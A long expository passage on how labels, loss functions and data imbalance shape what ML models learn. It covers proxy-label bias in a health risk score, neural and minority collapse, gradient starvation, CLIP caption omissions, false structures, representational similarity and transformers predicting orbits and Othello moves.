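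The score predicted cost almost equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' needs. The effect resembles a higher r for Black patients, because some of their illness never showed up in the label.

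In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. A real model would have to predict their health, so it would probably raise the proportion by less.

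A more practical test was to train new models in the same way on different labels. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The figures are for the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
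| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a developer who judged the models only by how well they predicted cost would have kept the original label.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. They could consider for the program anyone who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who eventually joined were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each score level.

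The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for health. Patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, and if these are more common among Black patients, the study underestimates the gap. But the study could detect the gap only because it included health records as well as costs.

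### When the model cannot represent the truth

All strictly proper losses have the same best prediction, the true probability, but the choice between them matters when the model isn't flexible enough to give that prediction everywhere. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. This is a different problem from a misspecified objective, because the labels and the loss may be fine, but any model that training can produce will be wrong.

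Suppose half of all cases have a 50% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 1% chance. Training can produce only model A or model B.

| | Prediction for the 50% cases | Prediction for the 1% cases | Extra Brier score | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.024 |

The extra loss is the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. Model A has the lower extra loss under the Brier score, and model B under log loss. Log loss penalises the difference between 1% and 10% more than the difference between 50% and 65%, even though the second gap is wider. Training on more data would only make the choice of model under each loss more certain. "Why is a model confident when it is wrong?" discusses this problem.

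In *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, Li, Han and Jun (2026) judge a model by the average absolute distance between its predictions and the true mean outcome. Training on absolute error is different because it would lead to the median. They prove that if the best available model has an average distance of ε, training on squared error can pick one with a distance of about half the square root of ε, even with unlimited data and perfect labels.

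Suppose a bank has no fraudulent payments. One model gives a fraud probability of 1 to one payment in a hundred and 0 to the rest, so its average distance from the truth and its average squared error are both 0.01. A second model gives 0.05 to every payment, so its average distance is 0.05 and its average squared error is 0.0025. Training on squared error therefore selects the second model, even though it is five times further from the truth on average. Log loss has the same weakness, and Li and colleagues show that it can do much worse when models are allowed to give probabilities near 0 or 1.

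Li and colleagues analyse an alternative that tests each candidate model against every other candidate, called a challenger. At each input, the challenger's score is the size of the candidate's error, counted as positive if the true outcome lies on the challenger's side of the candidate's prediction and negative otherwise. The method picks the candidate whose strongest challenger has the lowest average score. In the bank example, the challenger averages 0.01 against the first model and 0.049 against the second, so the method picks the first. They prove that with enough data the chosen model's distance is at most three times the best available, and that no method that has to pick from the given models can guarantee a smaller multiple.

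Average distance isn't always the right measure either. If the bank blocks every payment with a score above 0.5, the first model blocks 1% of honest payments and the second blocks none. The second is worse only if the bank uses the scores in some other way, such as adding them up to estimate its losses.

Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, starts from decisions like the bank's. Someone who acts when a predicted probability passes a threshold t is harmed by an error only if the prediction and the true probability fall on opposite sides of t. An established result expresses a proper loss as a weighted combination of such decisions. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the extra loss from predicting q instead of p is the integral of

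|t − p| w(t)

over the thresholds between p and q. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. Log loss gives t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half but about 101 at 1%. This is why log loss preferred model B, which was accurate about the rare event.

People may use the same model with different thresholds, and its developers may not know which thresholds will matter most. Sharma considers a fixed list of possible threshold distributions and a fixed total weight, with a minimum weight at every threshold so that no probability is ignored. The solution takes the highest of the distributions at each threshold, scales the resulting curve to fit the total, and raises it to the minimum wherever it falls below. In Sharma's example, this lowers the worst-case ratio of decision harm to training loss by 30% compared with the Brier score.

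The lower ratio didn't produce a clearly better model. In simulations, Sharma trained a simple logistic model on each of 20 random datasets. The figures below are the average harm from wrong decisions, multiplied by 1,000, under the least favourable of three threshold distributions.

| Training loss | Model can represent the truth | Model cannot represent the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.70 |
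| Brier score | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Average of the threshold distributions | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Sharma's loss | 0.30 | 16.98 |

Log loss had the lowest average harm when the model could represent the truth, although the differences were small compared with the variation between datasets. When the model couldn't, log loss did worst and the other three losses were practically tied. The harm was also more than fifty times greater in that case, and changing the loss reduced it by only about 4%. The experiments used synthetic data and one very simple kind of model, and Sharma, who used an AI system to help develop the mathematics and run them, does not claim independent verification.

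## How does a skewed loss change a model's internal representations?

A developer who knows the class weight in a loss can undo its effect on a model's probabilities, as the previous section showed. But a skewed loss can also keep a model from learning a distinction, and rescaling the output can't restore it. If a network responds to two rare diseases in exactly the same way, no formula applied to its output will tell them apart. Much of the evidence that skewed losses cause this kind of damage comes from simplified models and small networks.

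### The geometry of a trained classifier

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an input into a feature vector, the network's final representation of it. The last layer has a weight vector for each class. The raw score for a class is the dot product of its weight vector and the feature vector, which is high when the two are long and point in similar directions.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described and named neural collapse, which happens when training continues after a network has classified every training example correctly. The feature vectors of each class gather around their average, until the network represents all its training photographs of chickens almost identically. The class averages move to equal distances from their common centre and as far apart as possible. Measured from that centre,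 each class's average points in the same direction as its weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the K averages is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues reproduced this in a simplified model that keeps only the last layer. They treated the feature vectors as free variables, as though the earlier layers could produce any vector for any input, and capped the vectors' average squared length to imitate weight decay. They proved that when all classes are equally common, every solution that minimizes cross-entropy has the collapsed arrangement. Because the model contains no images, it doesn't account for any difficulty in telling images apart.

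### When rare classes merge

Fang and colleagues then made some classes rarer than others. As they raised R, the ratio of examples in each common class to examples in each rare class, the weight vectors of the rare classes moved closer together. At a finite threshold of R, the vectors became identical, which Fang and colleagues called minority collapse. Past that threshold, the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities for any input, so it can only guess between them.

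Training can leave rare classes confused with one another because this barely raises the average loss. Suppose a dataset has seven common classes with 5,000 photographs each and three rare ones with five each. A network that can't tell the rare classes apart can give the right one a probability of at most one third, so its loss on each rare photograph is at least ln 3, or about 1.10. Only 15 of the 35,015 photographs are rare, so the confusion adds about 0.0005 to the average loss. Keeping the three rare classes' weight vectors apart takes vector length, which weight decay penalises, and the same length lowers the average loss more when it is used for the common classes.

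Fang and colleagues found the threshold by solving their model numerically, and proved only that the vectors merge as R approaches infinity. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) derives an exact threshold for a close variant, which penalises the vectors' lengths instead of capping them. It also proves that the examples of each class still gather at one point, though the angles between classes depend on how many examples each class has. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives thresholds for networks whose features can't be negative. If weight decay is strong enough, even the common classes collapse to zero.

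Real image networks behaved similarly. Fang and colleagues trained two standard architectures, VGG and ResNet, on two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR10 (small photographs) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The rare classes' weight vectors merged once R was large enough, and for VGG on CIFAR10 the simplified model closely predicted the turning point. But complete merging can require an extreme imbalance. With seven common classes, the ResNet's rare-class vectors merged completely on CIFAR10 at a ratio of 5,000, which left one photograph in each rare class.

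Another experiment kept five or six images in each rare class and compared a balanced dataset with one that had a thousand times as many images in each common class. The extra images lowered accuracy on the rare classes, in some cases to below 10%, although no rare images had been removed or mislabelled.

Oversampling, a common remedy, repeats the rare examples during training. This changes the average loss in the same way as giving each rare example more weight. The figures below are for FashionMNIST at a ratio of 1,000.

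| Network | Common classes | Accuracy on rare classes | With oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Extra weight therefore changed what these networks learned as well as how they scaled their probabilities. The last column shows the best of four oversampling rates, chosen by test accuracy, so it somewhat overstates how well oversampling works. Repeating each rare image 1,000 times would restore equal angles in the simplified model, but that rate never gave the best accuracy. A network that sees the same six images thousands of times probably memorises them.

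Milder imbalance does less harm. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a small network trained on an imbalanced set of handwritten digits. The network first gave every image the same common label, then learned to tell the common classes apart, and finally the rare ones. By step 60 it classified everything correctly. Hong and Ling also proved that if the ratio of common to rare examples stays fixed while the number of examples grows, the balanced arrangement returns.

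*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reports nearly the balanced arrangement on CIFAR10 at imbalance factors up to 100. Feature vectors from the same class had an average similarity above 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. Their average similarity to the weight vectors of other classes was also close to the ideal −1/9, but this doesn't show that all the angles are equal. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that any K vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), however unevenly they are spread.

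Collapse is not in itself a sign of a good model. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse seen on training images did not appear on test images. In several settings, networks that had collapsed further in training did worse on new data.

### Language models collapse much less

In pretraining the classes are tokens, and some tokens are far rarer than others. But the theory for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly. "She poured a cup of" and "The country's main export is" might both come before "tea", but a likely alternative is "coffee" in the first case and "oil" in the second. A model that represented the two contexts identically would have to give "coffee" the same probability after both.

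Abrahao proves a version of this for the simplest case, a choice between two tokens in a category. The more that choice depends on context, the more the representations must vary. Abrahao also measured representations in 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts that lead to the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Under complete collapse, they would make up none of it, because all those contexts would share one representation. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the proportion showed no consistent trend with size. It is still not known how a skewed mixture of training text affects rare words inside a large language model.

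### How an easy feature starves the others

Even with balanced classes, cross-entropy can stop a network from learning a useful feature. The gradient on the scores is the prediction minus the label, so an example has almost no effect on the weights once the network classifies it correctly and confidently. If one easy feature is enough to do this, little gradient remains for learning the other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

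Suppose a model tells chickens from dogs using two measurements. The outline measurement is 1 for a chicken and −1 for a dog. The background measurement is 3 for grass and −3 for carpet, and in training every chicken is on grass and every dog is on carpet. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results to get a score s, and the probability it assigns to "chicken" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Both weights start at zero.

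If p is the probability the model gives to the right animal, the gradient has size 1 − p for the outline weight and 3(1 − p) for the background weight. The background weight therefore grows three times as fast. Since the background measurement is also three times as large, the background contributes nine times as much to the score as the outline. The table shows training with steps of size 0.01. The last two columns show the probability of "chicken" for a chicken on concrete, where the background measures 0.

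| Steps | Probability of the right animal in training | Gradient on the outline weight | Chicken on concrete | Chicken on concrete, trained on outline only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

After 1,000 steps the model classifies every training photograph with near certainty, but it has learned little about outlines. Further training would eventually help, because the gradient never quite reaches zero, but at this step size the model would need about 35 billion steps to reach 0.90 for the chicken on concrete.

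*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens in a two-class problem with two features whose learning is linked, in a network wide enough to behave almost linearly. They also showed it in a small ordinary network, which ignored one of the two input dimensions when they shifted the training points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

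The next experiments used tasks in which the easy feature was misleading. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit agreed with its label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A network trained in the usual way scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores instead of large weights, so becoming very confident on colour alone lowers the loss by less. This raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colours, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident about colour, so a digit's shape could outweigh its colour.

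The method also helped a model tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, and accuracy on them rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Both results depended on careful tuning, and for the digits the researchers chose the settings using the test conditions. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn the neglected features than that developers can recover them without knowing about the shortcut.

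Gradient starvation, in which a network learns an easy feature and ignores weaker ones, can be useful if the easy feature remains reliable after training, since the network may overfit less. Biased labels make a network more likely to learn a bad shortcut. If annotators label images "chicken" because they see grass, the background predicts their labels even better than it predicts the animals.

### What captions leave out

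Some models, such as CLIP, learn from captions instead of class labels. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a caption. Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch.

Image captions are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to facts about an image that its caption omits or misstates. In their example, the caption for a picture of a large black cat describes the cat as red and doesn't mention its size.

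Suppose captions always mention a cat's colour but never its size. A large black cat and a small black cat then have the same caption, and so the same caption vector. To match that vector as closely as possible, the image network must give both cats the same vector, discarding a size difference that is visible in the pixels. (A network that predicts moves in a game may represent different boards identically for a similar reason, as described in "Can a model reach a low loss with the wrong internal structure?".) Representing size would make the match worse, whereas in starvation, representing the neglected feature would have lowered the loss a little further.

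Cai and colleagues prove that the best solution depends only on the factors that captions describe reliably, and that small changes in those factors can be recovered from it. Adding more image–caption pairs of the same kind does not change this. The proof assumes unlimited data and vectors with exactly as many dimensions as there are reliable factors. It also replaces the contrastive loss with a stand-in that rewards matching pairs and widely spread vectors, and the two losses may have different best solutions.

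They therefore tested practical contrastive losses. In a simulation with ten independent factors, a second network could recover the captioned factors from the image vectors almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the factors were correlated, some of the omitted ones could be partly predicted from the others. The pattern was similar for real photographs of simple objects. The simulated captions got each misstated factor wrong about three-quarters of the time, so the results don't show how much damage an occasional wrong caption does.

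Losing a factor from its representation sometimes helped a model. In one test, two of the ten factors took unusual values after training. Models trained on captions that omitted suitable factors classified the new data better, because their representations ignored what had changed. On data like the training set, models trained on fuller captions predicted more accurately. Developers can omit a factor deliberately, for example by removing colour from the captions of the misleading digits, but only if they know which factor to remove.

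The evidence from large-scale training is only correlational. Cai and colleagues studied two versions of OpenCLIP trained on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Captions mentioned a typical colour 2.16% of the time but a typical stereotype only 0.0003% of the time. The models recognised animals and objects, which captions mention often, better than emotions and character traits. But emotions may also be harder to see in a photograph, so the comparison doesn't show whether caption frequency caused the difference.

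Contrastive training can merge rare classes too. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that if one class is common enough, the best solution puts all the others at a single point opposite it.

### Changing only the loss

The loss function affects a model's representations even when the data stay the same. In the simplified model with balanced classes, cross-entropy places the average representations of three classes at 120° to each other. Hong and Ling note that squared error places them at right angles instead.

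*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces cross-entropy with a loss designed to change the geometry of a model's representations. Under cross-entropy, a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can lower the loss further by making its weights larger, so without weight decay they can grow for as long as training lasts. Harmonic loss gives each class a centre and makes the class's probability proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the distance from the feature vector to the centre and n is a fixed exponent. If two centres are at distances 1 and 2 and n is 2, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling both distances leaves these probabilities unchanged, so scaling alone doesn't lower the loss. The weights settle at the class centres, which makes them easier to interpret.

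Baek and colleagues tested the harmonic loss on arithmetic problems, handwritten digits and a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report clearer representations than with cross-entropy and good results from less data. How the loss behaves in larger models is an open question, according to a summary of the work by their research institute. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), which tries other measures of distance, still describes research on the loss as limited in scope.

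The evidence on how the choice of loss interacts with biased data is weaker. In *Interpreting Bias in the Neural Networks*, Bangaru, Baru and Chakravarthula (2022) trained the same ResNet with six losses on three biased image datasets and compared the representations in its layers. The patterns of similarity between layers varied with the loss. On corrupted CIFAR images, accuracy ranged from about 25% with absolute error to 35% with a form of log loss. They recommend log losses for biased data, but they ran each experiment only three times. On one two-class dataset, accuracy was between 50% and 57% with every loss, little better than guessing.

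### A weak representation can still do its job

Something that takes up little room inside a network can matter as much as something that takes up more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

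The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each answer explained. The easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy answer. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network had never learned the hard task.

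Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to keep a larger share of the representation. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads it across more directions. Features common in the training data tend to take up a larger share too, so an imbalanced dataset can produce a lopsided representation even when the network computes the rare features just as well. Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks, although some combinations of task and architecture reversed them.

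Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both questions could answer both, but it looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

Minority collapse doesn't have this ambiguity, because two classes with identical weight vectors receive identical scores for every input, provided any constants added to their scores are equal. When a feature is merely faint, researchers need to test behaviour, for instance by changing only that feature and checking whether the model's answer changes.

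## Can a model reach a low loss with the wrong internal structure?

A model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is right and the loss isn't skewed, because a low loss shows only that the outputs match the labels on the inputs used to measure it. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) illustrates this with a woman in a foreign country who has to learn the local word for "fire truck". She looks at many pictures and hears the word whenever one contains a fire truck. But every picture with a fire truck also has a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. The word could mean a fire truck, a horizontal blue line, a blue line at any angle, or any line, and all four meanings fit every picture she has seen.

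Thesing and colleagues call the three wrong meanings false structures. A false structure is a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training example but disagrees with it elsewhere. Testing on new pictures won't expose it if the new fire trucks have blue lines too. A learner who relies on the line would score 100% on that test but miss every fire truck if someone erased the lines.

They then added a clue of this kind to the training data of a small network. The network received two numbers and had to output a label of 0 or 1. The correct label depended on which of seven bands the first number fell in, and it alternated from band to band. In some runs the second number was always zero. In others it was 0.0001 when the label was 1 and zero otherwise, so the second number alone was enough to determine the label.

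| Training examples | Second number | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Gives the answer away | The clue |
| 5,000 | Always zero | Neither rule |
| 5,000 | Gives the answer away | The clue |
| 10,000 | Always zero | The intended rule |

A network could learn the clue from seven examples, but 5,000 were too few for it to learn the bands. Thesing and colleagues also proved that a network of the same size could follow the intended rule with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, but training didn't find such a network when the clue was present.

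In another experiment, a network had to tell horizontal white stripes from vertical ones. The images with horizontal stripes were darker overall by an amount too small to see. After training on 60 images, the network classified 1,000 new images with the same shading perfectly. When the researchers swapped the shading so that the images with vertical stripes were darker, it got all 1,000 wrong. It seemed to be adding up the brightness of the pixels, but with fainter shading it made a few errors that this rule would not produce, and the researchers couldn't say exactly what it had learned, even in such a simple case.

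Thesing and colleagues conjecture that current training forces image classifiers in general to learn false structures, and that this is why tiny changes to an image can make them misclassify it. Two small experiments with planted clues are weak support for such a broad claim, but they do show that a model can reach a low loss, and even a perfect test score, with a rule that nobody intended.

### Do identical outputs mean identical representations?

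A fire-truck detector and a line detector give different answers to some pictures, so the right test can tell them apart. A harder case is a pair of models that give the same answers to everything. For a large family of models, the mathematics is reassuring. The family includes most language models and ordinary classifiers, and its members compute the probability of a label y for an input x as a softmax over dot products. If f(x) is the final representation of the input and g(y) is the vector for the label, then for any reference label y₀

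ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose f(x) consists of M numbers. M labels whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent give M linear equations in M unknowns, so the probabilities and the label vectors together determine f(x). If a second model gives the same probabilities for every input, the left-hand sides of the equations are the same for both models. The same linear map therefore turns one model's representations into the other's for every input.

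Such a map can rotate, stretch or shear the space, but any weighted sum of the numbers in one representation equals some weighted sum of the numbers in the other. The result requires more labels than the representation has dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, since its labels are about 50,000 tokens and it has far fewer dimensions. The result covers only the last layer.

But two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the result need not hold even approximately when the KL divergence between the models' probabilities is small.

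In the proof, a model's label vectors can be pictured as equal-length spokes of a wheel, with the representation of each input pointing close to the spoke for its correct label. Shuffling the labels among the spokes, and moving each group of inputs along with its label, produces a second model. Every input is still as close to its own label as before, but the labels have new neighbours. For most shuffles, no linear map can undo this, because rotating or stretching the wheel doesn't put the spokes back in their old order.

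The two models differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong labels, and longer spokes make those probabilities smaller. With six evenly spaced spokes of length 18 and input representations of length 1, the correct label gets a probability of 99.98%. Its two neighbours get about 0.01% each, and the other three get almost nothing. Shuffling the labels changes which wrong labels get the 0.01%. Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated pair of models. The linear similarity in the table is 1 when each representation is a linear transformation of the other.

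| Length of label vectors | KL divergence between the models | Linear similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The amount by which cross-entropy loss exceeds its minimum is a KL divergence, so the same construction applies to the loss. If every input has a single correct label, two models can get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss and still have very different representations.

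Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real training. They trained a ResNet twice on CIFAR-10, limiting its final representation to two numbers so that they could plot it. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the linear similarity was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close. The experiment therefore shows only that models with nearly equal losses can arrange the classes differently, which is a weaker finding than the theorem. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. In tests on artificial data, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

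### The information in unlikely answers

If the differences between models lie in tiny probabilities, a measure sensitive to those probabilities should reveal them. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) uses the logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax. Its logit distance is the root of the average squared difference between two models' logits, after shifting each input's logits to average zero. In the wheel with spokes of length 18, moving a label from next to the correct one to directly opposite it changes the label's logit from 9 to −18. The logit distance reflects this full change, even though the label's probability is negligible in both positions.

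They proved that a small logit distance guarantees a high linear similarity. A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only if no probability ever falls below some minimum τ, and even then the squared logit distance can be as large as

(4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of one millionth would allow a squared logit distance of about 23. Real models give many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

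This matters for distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The usual loss is the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 annotated attributes, such as the colour of its crest. They made sure that a linear classifier could predict both the class and the attribute from the teacher's representation. They then trained students with different losses and tried to predict the same facts from the students.

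| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Linear similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 3%. The student trained on KL divergence had the highest class accuracy of the four, but a linear classifier could recover almost nothing about crests from it. The student might still encode the attributes in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

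The theory may not be the whole explanation. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise it, so the latter may have been harder to train. Matching logits also has a drawback, because a teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be noise that the student should ignore. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

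### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law for that force also applied to problems Kepler's ellipses couldn't address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them.

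They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, with random masses, positions and speeds. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's. They recorded each solar system as a sequence of coordinates, at one-week intervals in half of the sequences and six-month intervals in the other half. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn the coordinates into tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network used for language models, to predict the next token. The training set contained 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens.

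The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. It could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that had already learned Newton's law should need very few examples, because the force is a simple function of the masses and the distance. They trained the transformer on 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied it to five separate samples of simulated galaxies. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the predictions for each sample. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is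 the distance between them.

| Source | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. A cautious reading is that the transformer's predictions followed no single rule. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so finding five doesn't show that the transformer contained five laws of physics. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it had learned shortcuts that work for positions but not for forces.

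A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly recovered Newton's law in every sample. The comparison somewhat favored this model, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the motion. A light planet's path depends very little on its own mass, even though the force on it is proportional to that mass.

### Testing what a model assumes

The force experiment is one case of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a few examples. An ordinary probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's representation. If it succeeds, the representation contains the fact in some form, but the network may not use it.

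To apply the probe, researchers first choose a set of underlying states, such as all the possible boards in a game. They give every board a random label of 0 or 1, train the model on a small number of labelled games, and record its predictions for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that bases its predictions on the board should give those sequences the same label under every labelling. For sequences that lead to different boards, its predictions should often differ. The probe scores both properties on a scale from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

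For the orbits, the researchers used 100 invented tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also tested five kinds of network on a walker who moves left, moves right or stays put along a short line. The networks did well when the line had two positions and less well as the line grew to five. With five positions, the LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 for treating equal states alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

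Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board, was harder. The networks were trained on 20 million games to predict the next move, and their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. The table compares how networks with and without this training responded to the invented tasks.

| Network | Same board, same answer: untrained → trained | Different boards, different answers: untrained → trained |
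|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks more consistent about identical boards, but made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that this was partly because two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained a Mamba network to draw the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

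The equations for the final representation help explain this. If the players choose at random among the legal moves, two boards with the same legal moves have the same probabilities for the next move. A network that predicts those probabilities perfectly must give both boards the same final representation, provided it meets the conditions described earlier. A network could therefore minimize the loss by predicting the legal moves, without keeping track of the whole board. Captions that leave out a cat's size had a similar effect on the image networks in the previous section.

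An earlier layer could still contain the full board. But the networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour had more pieces. So the other networks made less use of whatever they had stored about the board.

### Can a transformer learn Newton's law?

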